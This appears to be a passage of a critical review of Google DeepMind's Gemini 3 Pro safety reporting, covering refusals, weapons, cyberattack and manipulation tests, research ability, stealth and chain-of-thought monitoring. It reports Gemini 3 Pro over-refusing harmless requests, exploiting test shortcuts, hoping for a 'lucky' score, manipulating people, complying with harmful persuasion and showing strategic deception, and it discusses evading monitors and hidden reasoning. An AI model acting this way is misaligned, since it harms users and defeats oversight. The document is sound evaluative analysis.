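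Without base rates, readers also can't compare Gemini 3 Pro with other companies' models. If a rival reported that its model gave forbidden answers to 2% of harmful prompts, nobody could say whether Gemini 3 Pro was better or worse, because "10.4 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro" only compares it with Google's earlier model. Published rates would give readers a starting point, though comparing them would still take care because each company writes its own prompts and rules.

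Readers also cannot add the 10.4 points to the 8.6-point gain that Google reported in May for the updated 2.5 Pro over Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Google has since changed its tests again.

Google uses "non-egregious" for setbacks that it considers minor. Its automated tests produce somewhat variable results, so staff look through the flagged answers for anything egregious or dangerous. Google says they found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives (acceptable answers that the grader had flagged) or not egregious. Checking by hand is good practice, but Google does not say how many answers its staff read, what would have counted as egregious, or how many cases fell outside "overwhelmingly". It also does not report a similar check on the improvements. A grader that wrongly flags acceptable answers could have inflated the old model's score as easily as the new one's, and then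 part of the 10.4-point gain would not be real.

In *Gemini 3* (2025), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was scathing about the "non-egregious" label attached to the percentage: "I love a good stat listed only as getting worse". He agreed that the text test was the most important of the five, but thought Google's information and its presentation compared badly with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The lack of base rates alone justifies much of that complaint.

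Mowshowitz also found the last row disappointing. He wrote that Gemini models had long refused harmless requests for silly reasons, and that the problem had become "actively worse".

Google's card describes the unjustified-refusals test as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe". By that definition, a rise of 3.7 points ought to be an improvement, which seems at first to contradict him. But the wording closely resembles that of an older instruction-following test, which occupied the same row in the 2.5 Pro card and on which a higher score was better. The footnote on signs still mentions instruction following, even though that test is no longer in the table.

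Mowshowitz is right all the same. The row is called "unjustified refusals", so a plus most naturally means more of them. Google also attached "non-egregious" to the figure, a label it uses for losses. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card (2026), the label appears beside two small rises in safety violations but not beside a small fall in unjustified refusals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card (2026) confirms this reading, because it keeps the same row and description and adds the words "Lower is better".

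He thought Google's aversion to risk was the most likely cause of the rise, but he had weaker evidence for this. A more cautious model should break fewer rules and refuse harmless requests more often, which would fit the first row. But the model also gave more forbidden answers about images, which extra caution would not produce, and five differences without base rates are not enough to establish the cause.

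The rise in refusals also fits poorly with the rest of the card. In May, Google had named over-refusal as one of the two main safety limitations of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 Pro turned down acceptable requests more often than 2.5 Pro did. Yet Google wrote that it was "keeping unjustified refusals low" and no longer listed over-refusal among the model's limitations or main risks.

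## The FSF report on misuse: weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation

The 25-page FSF report contains Google's evidence for its severe-risk verdicts. Three of the areas it covers involve misuse, where a person does harm with the model's help: weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Only the cyberattack results triggered an alert, and Google published scores for them. It published mostly verbal judgments for weapons, and it gave ratios for manipulation that are hard to interpret without more data.

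### The weapons tests

Google DeepMind tested for uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red teaming by experts. It did this to apply the weapons CCL, which now depends on expected harm.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to run and score, but a high score does not prove much because Google treats the knowledge they test as necessary but not sufficient for building a weapon. Gemini 3 Pro made statistically significant gains on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology. Its score on the Cloning Scenarios section, which covers planning work on DNA, was notably higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the previous best Gemini model. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in complex virus experiments, did not change significantly.

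Low scores on such tests used to be evidence that a model was safe. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was beating 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions, even within the experts' own specialties, according to a post from the evaluation group METR (2026). Companies now need other evidence, so the open-ended questions and red teaming matter more.

Google asked open-ended questions covering different kinds of attackers, equipment and intended harm. Google found that the answers were generally accurate but contained little that was not already on the web and lacked the detail a poorly equipped attacker would need. Where the model helped, it mainly saved time.

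For the red teaming, experts wrote detailed scenarios and divided each into stages. Each stage came with a short summary of what someone could find using the internet alone, and the experts tried to get better information from the model. Google reported "minimal uplift" for all four kinds of weapon. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was already online.

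Outside testers reached similar conclusions. For chemical and biological weapons, they found the model might save time for technically trained people but was of little use to people with less training, and sometimes hindered them. For radiological and nuclear weapons, they rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google did not explain how the grades differ.

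Google's own open-ended tests also covered chemical weapons this time, an improvement on the testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it left all such questioning to outsiders. But Google did not say how many questions it asked, how many experts took part or how often an answer gave real help. It also ran the full set of tests on a "similar earlier version" of the model and only limited checks on the final one, which it judged not materially more capable.

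The time savings are the most debatable part. A trained person who works faster might attempt something they would otherwise have given up on, and the CCL is supposed to include that in expected harm. Google judged the effect too small to matter and may well be right, but it published no estimate of the time saved or of the harm that might follow.

### Why the weapons alert went away

In August 2025 Google had reached a more worrying conclusion about an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel before it answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had passed the weapons alert threshold and that Google needed more study to determine whether the model had reached the CCL itself.

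The main reason was a red-teaming exercise with eight experts from Google and seven from outside. They examined every stage of an attack by someone with few resources, then estimated how much the model would improve that person's chances of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chances without AI varied, but they thought the model gave substantially more help than web searches in some parts of the process. Google therefore wrote a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch.

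Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alert, although it scored higher than Deep Think in Cloning Scenarios and about the same on virology. Google also announced, based on a later analysis it did not describe, that Deep Think had not reached the CCL after all.

Google justifies the new framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", and there is a decent argument for this. An attacker has to get through every stage, so help with the easy ones may not achieve much. In an invented plot with three stages, suppose a novice has a 50%, a 50% and a 1% chance of success, or 1 in 400 overall. A model that raises the first two chances to 90% gives "substantial uplift in some parts", but the overall chance is still only about 1 in 120. A model that raises only the last chance, from 1% to 20%, makes it 1 in 20. The new definition is meant to separate those two models,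 and a test that looks at stages one by one could miss the difference.

The same example shows why people might distrust the change. The less helpful of the two models still more than tripled the novice's chance of success. Whether that increase counts as severe depends on how many people would try and how many they would kill. Google has not published its figures for either.

In one way, the new wording made the rule stricter. The old CCL covered "low-resourced" attackers, while the new one also covers people with medium resources, who are more likely to be able to use the model's answers.

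Differences between the models may also explain some of the difference in results, since Gemini 3 Pro launched without its own Deep Think mode. The red teams reported "substantial uplift" in places for Deep Think and "minimal uplift" for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro might have stayed below the old threshold as well. But it would be a little surprising if a model with equal or better scores on biology questions were less useful to an attacker.

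Mowshowitz asked Gemini 3 about Google's decision and broadly agreed with its answer, which was that the decision was "scientifically defensible but structurally risky". That seems about right for the rule, but the result is harder to defend because the model and the definition changed at the same time. Google could have cleared this up in two sentences by reporting whether Gemini 3 Pro would have passed the old threshold and whether Deep Think would have passed the new one. Without that information, neither Google nor its critics can show whether it changed the threshold to suit its new model.

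The change reduced safety less than it might have, because Google kept its safeguards against weapons misuse as a precaution. But it described them less fully than it had for Deep Think, where it listed automated monitoring of use, human review of anything suspicious and the power to disable accounts. In the FSF report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that guardrails "may include" filters and training, and mentioned neither monitoring nor a safety case. It also wrote that red teams continually test the safeguards, but gave no results.

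### The laboratory trial

On-screen tests cannot show whether someone could do the physical work. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice and hard to put into words. Mowshowitz thought Google was relying on its models' lack of this knowledge and had no good plan for noticing when they acquired it.

Google's one piece of evidence on this point was preliminary results from a randomized trial run by an outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did biology in a real laboratory with or without AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google called the results "a useful signal" and cited the trial as evidence for its verdict, but did not say what the results were. Mowshowitz understandably asked what readers were supposed to be looking at.

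Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the trial's full results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The paper matches everything Google had disclosed about the trial, including the Gemini 2.5 models, the internet-only control group and the funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Panoplia had by then changed its name to Active Site, as Parry, Williams and colleagues note in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

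The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one, with 77 people, could also use AI. That group had the best models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

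Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group tended to do better on smaller measures. In the cell culture task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI made success somewhat less likely) to 2.62.

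The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and some lowered their estimates of the risk. It supports Google's view that a model's strong scores on biology questions do not mean it can turn beginners into competent virologists. Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

However, the trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

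The trial has two further limitations as evidence about Gemini 3 Pro. Participants struggled with molecular cloning partly because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Gemini 3 Pro notably improved at planning that kind of work. The trial also studied novices, whereas the new CCL includes attackers with medium resources, who may be trained or able to hire people who are. The outside testers thought trained people were the ones Gemini 3 Pro might help.

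Google could hardly have run such a trial on Gemini 3 Pro before launch, because a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was under way. In the METR post, one of the people who ran the study suggests holding trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. That seems sensible, at least for models whose safeguards a company can tighten after release.

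### Cyberattacks: 11 out of 12, then 0 out of 13

The cyberattack CCL also depends on expected harm. To judge it, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. It worked with specialists to estimate what each stage cost the attackers and how much AI might reduce that cost.

Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on a later version of the benchmark it had used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This version has 50 challenges, each of which requires the model to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and crossed the alert threshold.

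The model solved two of the 11 challenges through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google still counted both because its specialists read the transcripts and concluded that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts. They also thought the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier. Excluding the two would give a score of 9 of 12, still a clear improvement.

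Mowshowitz found the shortcuts more troubling than Google did, since the model had in effect hacked the test. His concern is reasonable, because a real attacker can use any route that works, and finding an unplanned one is arguably better evidence of skill. But he overstated Google's finding when he wrote that Google had confirmed the model could have won without the shortcuts. Google described a judgment based on transcripts, not a second run with the shortcuts closed off.

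Google counted a challenge as solved if Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in at least one of 75 attempts, applying the same one-success rule as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rule makes sense for a warning system, because an attacker can run a model many times and keep the one result that works. Making many attempts also helps to detect rare successes. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a challenge, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 10% with ten attempts, 53% with 75 and 87% with 200.

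The score is the same for a model that succeeds once in 75 attempts and one that succeeds every time. The second would be much more useful to a criminal, especially against a real target, where 74 failures might attract attention. Google did not publish the success rate per attempt.

The number of attempts also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200, and Deep Think had 50 on the hard challenges. Google wrote that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro benefited from "increased attempt budgets" compared with earlier generations. This is true relative to Deep Think, but 2.5 Pro had more attempts than 3 Pro, which gave the older model an advantage in this respect.

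Google gave Gemini 3 Pro a web search tool and other software that the earlier models had not had, and let it take more steps in each attempt. Some of the jump from 6 to 11 may therefore come from these advantages. Google acknowledged that the scores are not strictly comparable and said it would rather measure its newest model accurately than keep the test the same. That is the right priority for deciding whether Gemini 3 Pro is dangerous, but it makes the jump an unreliable measure of how fast Gemini is improving. In August, Google DeepMind had reported 4 of 12 for Deep Think, after making several of the challenges more realistic and therefore harder.

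Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, so they can barely measure further progress. Google had expected this and commissioned a second set of 13, which simulate whole attacks instead of single tasks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded from this preliminary result that the model was still below the CCL.

Mowshowitz objected that a model had passed the old test and Google was now pointing to a new one that nobody could see. Keeping the challenges secret is reasonable, since a model might learn the answers if they were published, but Google could still have described how far Gemini 3 Pro got in them.

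That matters because the CCL is about uplift to a person, and the score of zero measures only what the model could do alone from start to finish. A model that completed four out of five stages in every attack would also score 0 out of 13, but it would be extremely useful to someone who could handle the fifth. Google had made much the same point in August, writing that "even partial automation" of the key skills could reduce the resources an attacker needs. The zero is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks unaided, but weaker evidence about what a capable person could do with it.

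The outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks and did better on easy tasks than hard ones. Google said this was consistent with its own results.

Mowshowitz concluded that Gemini 3 "likely provides substantial cyberattack uplift" and that Google was playing it down. He relied partly on Anthropic's recent reports of cyberattacks, which are only indirect evidence about a Google model. His conclusion is compatible with Google's, because "substantial" uplift might still fall short of a CCL defined by severe harm. By reporting that the model had reached the alert threshold, Google acknowledged that it may be getting close to the CCL. Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger still by February 2026, according to the passage of its model card that the governance site ConductAtlas reproduces, and Google again judged it above the alert threshold and below the CCL.

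### Manipulation: 610 people and some flashcards

Google was unusual in treating manipulation as a severe risk. Mowshowitz disliked almost everything about how Google tested for it, but he thought the company was right to include it and that the other big labs should too.

For the manipulation CCL, Google DeepMind measured how often the model tries to manipulate (propensity) and how well the manipulation works (efficacy). It based its verdict mainly on efficacy.

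To measure Gemini 3 Pro's propensity to manipulate, Google had it talk to a chatbot playing a person making a decision, and counted the manipulative tactics in Gemini's replies. Google also counted them in the conversations from its study with real people. Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether Google had told it to persuade the user or only to help the user decide. Google gave no figures. Mowshowitz called this "maddening and alarming" and guessed that the numbers must be pretty bad.

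For the efficacy study, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through the online platform Prolific. In the "adversarial" condition, 421 of them talked to a model that had instructions to win them over to a position and a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google measured each person's opinion before and afterward, and checked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. It is unclear whether all 421 talked to Gemini 3 Pro or some talked to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google compared with it.

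In the study with people, the control group had flashcards and no chatbot. Mowshowitz mistakenly wrote that in the control condition Google prompted the model to help the user reach a decision, which was the control for the simulated propensity test.

The mistake affects his complaint that Google compared a model using "dirty tricks" to persuade with one that was not persuading at all, so that nobody could tell how much the tricks added. In fact, both groups saw persuasive material. But his underlying objection still holds, and is arguably stronger, because the groups differed in even more ways than he thought. One group talked with a model that had a goal and a list of tricks, while the other read cards.

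Google reported the results as odds ratios, and Mowshowitz picked out two for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.44 and 3.57. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 3.5 means the odds of a person changing their mind were 3.5 times as high with the chatbot as with the flashcards. You can't work out from the ratio alone how many people changed their minds, so the table shows what it would mean with three invented starting points.

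| People who change their minds with flashcards | Odds | Odds times 3.5 | People who change their minds with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 7 in 100 |
| 20 in 100 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 47 in 100 |
| 60 in 100 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 84 in 100 |

The chatbot wins over five extra people in a hundred in the top row and 27 in the middle row. Google published the ratio but not the baseline, and Mowshowitz assumed the company did not want anyone to know how effective the model was.

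### What the larger study added

Four months later Google published the kind of numbers he had asked for, but from a different and much larger set of experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided imaginary savings between two funds or chose between two made-up food supplements. The flashcards also favored one side.

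The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if a person who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned the intended way moved at least half of the remaining distance toward full agreement. The percentages and ratios below come from their raw counts.

| Outcome | Flashcards | Gemini 3 Pro, told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
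|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 65% | 3.4 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Public policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 56% | 1.5 |
| Public policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 59% | 1.0 |

The effects in finance were large. Almost two-thirds of the people who had favored one fund switched to the other after talking to the model, though the money was imaginary and most of them presumably had no strong feelings about it. The effects on policy views were much smaller. They are probably the better comparison with the launch study, which also used petitions and donations, so that study's odds ratios of around 3.5 may have been on the high side. This inference is tentative because the two studies differ in more than size.

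Akbulut and colleagues also addressed the objection about manipulative tactics by adding a third group. In this group, they gave the model a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of its replies still contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% when it was told to use them. On most measures, the model did not persuade significantly more people when it was told to manipulate them. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, though they may not have caused it.

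This gives some support to Google's statement at launch that more frequent manipulation had not made the model more effective. It also partly answers Mowshowitz's question about how often the model manipulates. In simulated conversations where it only had to help someone decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, which is not as bad as he had feared. But these tactics were counted by an AI judge, which agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples and with people only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones. There are still no figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the size of the increase Google reported at launch remains unknown.

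The larger study weakens the launch verdict in one way, because Google had tested only British participants before releasing the model worldwide. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on almost every measure, and the researchers warned that findings from one country may not apply in another.

The launch study was also too small to show reliably whether Gemini 3 Pro is more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google found no significant difference in efficacy between the two and treated this as reassuring. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the odds of flipping someone's belief were more than twice as high with the newer model, but that the error bars were too wide to settle the question. They thought the most likely explanation was that Gemini 3 Pro really is more persuasive.

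That is a fair reading of the belief results. But Mowshowitz noticed that Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor on behavior, and he could not tell whether it had failed or had refused to try. The safest conclusion is that the study was too small to rank the two models. Google wrote that the results "did not near alert thresholds", but it has not said what those thresholds are.

Mowshowitz worried more broadly that the study tested the wrong situation. People who meet a chatbot for the first time in an experiment may be on their guard. He was more concerned about an AI adviser that someone has relied on for months to write their emails and manage their life, and researchers can't learn much about that from studying a single conversation.

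### Would the model agree to persuade people of terrible things?

Neither of Google's studies with human participants shows whether Gemini 3 Pro would refuse to argue for something seriously harmful. King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the larger study did not test safeguards or forbidden topics such as terrorism, which Google covers separately.

Before launch, outside testers gave the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects including radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy, with an emphasis on how malicious people might use it. Google DeepMind reported that the overall rate of "overtly harmful" responses, as measured by the testers' own automated classifier, was low, but it did not give the figure.

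Kowal and colleagues, who mostly publish through the safety research group FAR.AI, got a much more alarming result in February 2026. They instructed models to persuade a user of clearly harmful positions, including support for violence, human trafficking and child abuse, and counted how often the models tried. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without any jailbreak, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than 10% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

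The tests measured different things, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. FAR.AI measured how often the model obeyed direct orders to persuade someone of something harmful. The testers averaged over a large set of prompts, whose contents nobody has published. If, for example, one in fifty of those prompts had resembled FAR.AI's and the model had obeyed every time, they would have added only two percentage points to the overall rate. The testers also used an earlier version of the model, and their classifier may have applied a narrower standard for "overtly harmful" than FAR.AI's measure, which counted any attempt to persuade.

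The FAR.AI result depends heavily on the reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro attempted to persuade in about 90% of the harmful cases when set to reason briefly, but in only about 25% when set to reason at length, so the headline "almost any request" describes its worst result. It still complied 75% of the time when the researchers removed two sentences from their instructions, one describing the task as research and one urging the model to try as hard as it could. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever complied at either reasoning setting, so Google could presumably have trained Gemini to refuse more reliably.

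None of this shows that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the manipulation CCL, which depends on how well a model can change people's minds, not whether it agrees to try. But refusing is an obvious safeguard against this kind of misuse, and Google's stated precautions at launch focused on weapons and cyberattacks. How persuasive the model would be on these subjects is unknown. Kowal and colleagues considered it unethical to test this on people, and King wrote that Google was still working out how to study even deeply held personal beliefs ethically.

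## The FSF report on AI research ability, misalignment and readable reasoning

Google DeepMind's tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation cover deliberate misuse by people. The rest of the FSF report is mostly about harm that could happen without a malicious user. Google tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could do AI research and whether it could evade human oversight, and checked whether people can still follow the model's written reasoning. It concluded that the model had reached none of the CCLs in these areas. That is probably right, but the evidence about the model's capabilities is much stronger than the evidence about how it would behave.

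### Could Gemini 3 Pro do AI research?

A model that is good at AI research could speed up AI development so much that other dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Google also worries that criminals could use such a model to build harmful AI, and that its own researchers could come to rely on a system that quietly undermines their work. These scenarios have no precedent, so Google DeepMind did not try to estimate how much harm they would do. It set two CCLs by judgment:

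- Automation: the model can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.
- Acceleration: people have used the model to develop AI, and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past.

In version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft for models at these levels than for models at any of the misuse CCLs. Someone who stole a model that could automate AI research might use it to build far more powerful ones.

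No test before release can settle whether a model has reached the acceleration CCL, because Google can only find out whether a model has sped up AI progress after researchers have used it for a while. Google therefore tested for automation and drew its conclusion about acceleration from the result.

The test was RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. Each one takes a person several hours. Google used five of them and left out two that need internet access.

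Google scored Gemini 3 Pro on the best of 16 attempts at each task, with two hours for each attempt, or 32 hours per task. It ran 24 attempts and used bootstrapping to estimate the best result from 16. This means drawing 16 results at random from the 24, recording the best one and repeating this many times. The spread of those best results gives the margin of error. One task involves using small training runs to predict how large ones will turn out. Google used the average for that task because the model can't see its score and so can't pick its best attempt.

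Keeping the best result favors the model, since one lucky run out of 24 can raise the score a good deal. That is sensible in a safety test, where missing a dangerous ability is worse than overrating a harmless one. In a transcript Google quoted, Gemini 3 Pro similarly proposed, with time running out, to run the scoring program once more and "perhaps get a lucky low validation loss".

Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the prediction task and on the task of making a training script run faster. It did about as well as they had on the other three tasks. Google wrote that the overall score was "still substantially below the alert threshold", but published neither the score nor the threshold.

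Google DeepMind published the score three months later, in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 1.04, on a scale where 1 means matching a human-written solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in Deep Think mode, which Google said was also below the alert threshold. Unless Google changed the threshold between the two models, the one it used for Gemini 3 Pro must also have been higher than 1.27.

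That makes it harder to accept, as written, Google's argument that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model is unlikely to speed up AI progress much "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low". The argument works for a model that fails the tasks, because if it can't do small, well-defined pieces of research, it can hardly do the whole job. But an average of 1.04 is not low in the ordinary sense. Once a model matches the human solutions, RE-Bench gives little idea of how it would handle the rest of the job, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

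The inference from automation to acceleration is also weak. A model doesn't have to replace a research team to make it faster, because people can supply the judgment the model lacks. RE-Bench tests a model by itself, but Google expects in its framework that acceleration will come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone".

A model can be excellent at the kind of engineering that RE-Bench tests and still have only a limited effect on how long research takes, which supports Google's position. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time on such engineering, and a model cuts that time in half. The whole project then takes 85% as long, so research goes about 18% faster. If the model did the engineering instantly, research would go 43% faster. Google has not put a number on "substantially accelerating", so it is unclear whether either speedup would count.

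Version 3.0 lets Google judge these CCLs from information about its own progress, on the reasonable ground that no outsider is likely to work harder at using Gemini for AI research. The FSF report includes no such information to support Google's verdict. A rough estimate of how much time Gemini was saving Google's researchers would have been more relevant to acceleration than any benchmark score.

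Mowshowitz called this the most important of the risk areas and said of Google's verdict, "I buy this." He noted that Gemini 3 Pro beat the human result on two of the five tasks and came close on a third, although it had two hours and the humans had eight. That comparison favors the model, because on most tasks Google kept the best of 16 attempts. His conclusion still seems right for Gemini 3 Pro. The best reason is that the model had barely improved on three of the five tasks, which outsiders can check in Google's chart even though they can't see the threshold.

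### Could it hide what it was doing?

Proving that a model is not misaligned is very hard, since a model with goals of its own might behave well whenever it detected signs of monitoring. Google DeepMind tried to make the easier case that Gemini 3 Pro could not do severe damage even if it were misaligned.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had set out the argument in 2025. They considered three ways a model could cause severe harm from inside a company, by sabotaging its code, research or decisions. They argued that for any of these the model would need basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own setup. It would also need to match the most skilled humans at stealth, the ability to get around oversight. By their argument, a model that lacks either ability is safe, whatever its goals.

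The situational awareness tests typically require the model to notice something about its own configuration and use it to finish a task. The stealth tests give the model an objective to pursue without alerting a monitoring system. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. These results were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, though Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better on two awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge.

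The FSF report is careless in places. It refers to five stealth tests near the start but four later on, and gives the score out of four. That could be a typo, or Google could have dropped a test without explaining why. Google also gave the model 50 attempts at each challenge but didn't say how many had to succeed for the challenge to count as solved.

As with the weapons tests, Google ran these on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and expected the final one to perform similarly. That is reasonable, but these scores can change quickly between related models. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is built on Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded almost every time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had consistently solved. Google tested it in Deep Think mode, so longer reasoning may explain part of the improvement.

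Mowshowitz objected to the whole category and said he would rename it. He wrote that stealth and situational awareness make a misaligned model more dangerous but "are not themselves misalignment". He also said a model doesn't need them to cause a catastrophe. He would not expect things to go well if a highly capable model had badly wrong goals, even if it was bad at hiding them.

Google could agree with his first point, since it tests for inability because it can't yet measure goals reliably. His second point is the damaging one, because a low stealth score proves little if a model can do severe harm without stealth.

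*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined that premise as Google had used it in its argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six outside reviewers worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They praised Google for publishing the argument and for laying out its structure unusually clearly, but found that Google had not established that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Google had supported the claim mainly by arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, which the reviewers called an intuitive analogy.

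Their counterexamples were two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million.

The Knight Capital case is weaker than it looks, because the loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike case is hard to dismiss, because a single bad change got through the normal checks even though nobody was hiding anything. To cause such a failure deliberately, a model might need the right access and one careless reviewer more than great skill at concealment.

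Barrett and colleagues also pointed out that Google's safety argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which Google is building. An assistant that understands its own setup, for example, is more useful. The argument can therefore only work for a limited time, and they wanted Google to state what evidence would show that it no longer holds.

None of these scores could have stopped the release on its own, because the framework sets no conditions for accepting misalignment risk. Google considered its AI research tests the more mature way to manage the same risk. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, covers AI research and misalignment with a single set of CCLs based on research ability.

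The scores did influence how Google read other evidence. Outside testers made the worrying finding that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model had done poorly on an exploratory test of stealth and situational awareness, even though the test's premise is disputed.

### What 99.98% readable means

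Gemini 3 Pro writes out a chain of thought before it answers. If that text reflects how the model reaches its decisions, a person or a program can read it and catch a bad plan in time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. It is fragile because changes in how companies train or design their models could make the reasoning unreadable or move it out of the text altogether.

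Google DeepMind found no sign of this in Gemini 3 Pro. It reported that 99.98% of the model's chains of thought appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about its output, with no drop from the previous generation.

The two measures, legibility and coverage, come from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind. They had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on each measure. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They graded only chains of thought from hard questions that the tested model had answered correctly, because a confused model may write confused thoughts without hiding anything.

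In that paper, the percentages are average grades. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.81% for legibility and 99.38% for coverage. Google instead described the Gemini 3 Pro figures as percentages of transcripts, though it may have worded an average loosely. The distinction makes little difference because the scores are so close to 100%.

Neither measure shows that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the model reached its answer the way it describes. A model could find the answer to a physics problem in a file it should not have opened, then write a flawless textbook derivation of it. The derivation would get full marks for both legibility and coverage, and a reader would miss the cheating. Emmons and colleagues state that their measures are distinct from faithfulness, and they recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

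Google nevertheless concluded that the written thoughts accurately show how Gemini 3 Pro reasons, at least when it can't do a task without reasoning. It argued that its training gives the model no incentive to write thoughts with a hidden meaning, and that the thoughts look readable. The argument is plausible, but Google reported no direct test of the conclusion, such as adding a hint to some questions and checking whether the thoughts mentioned the hint when the model used it.

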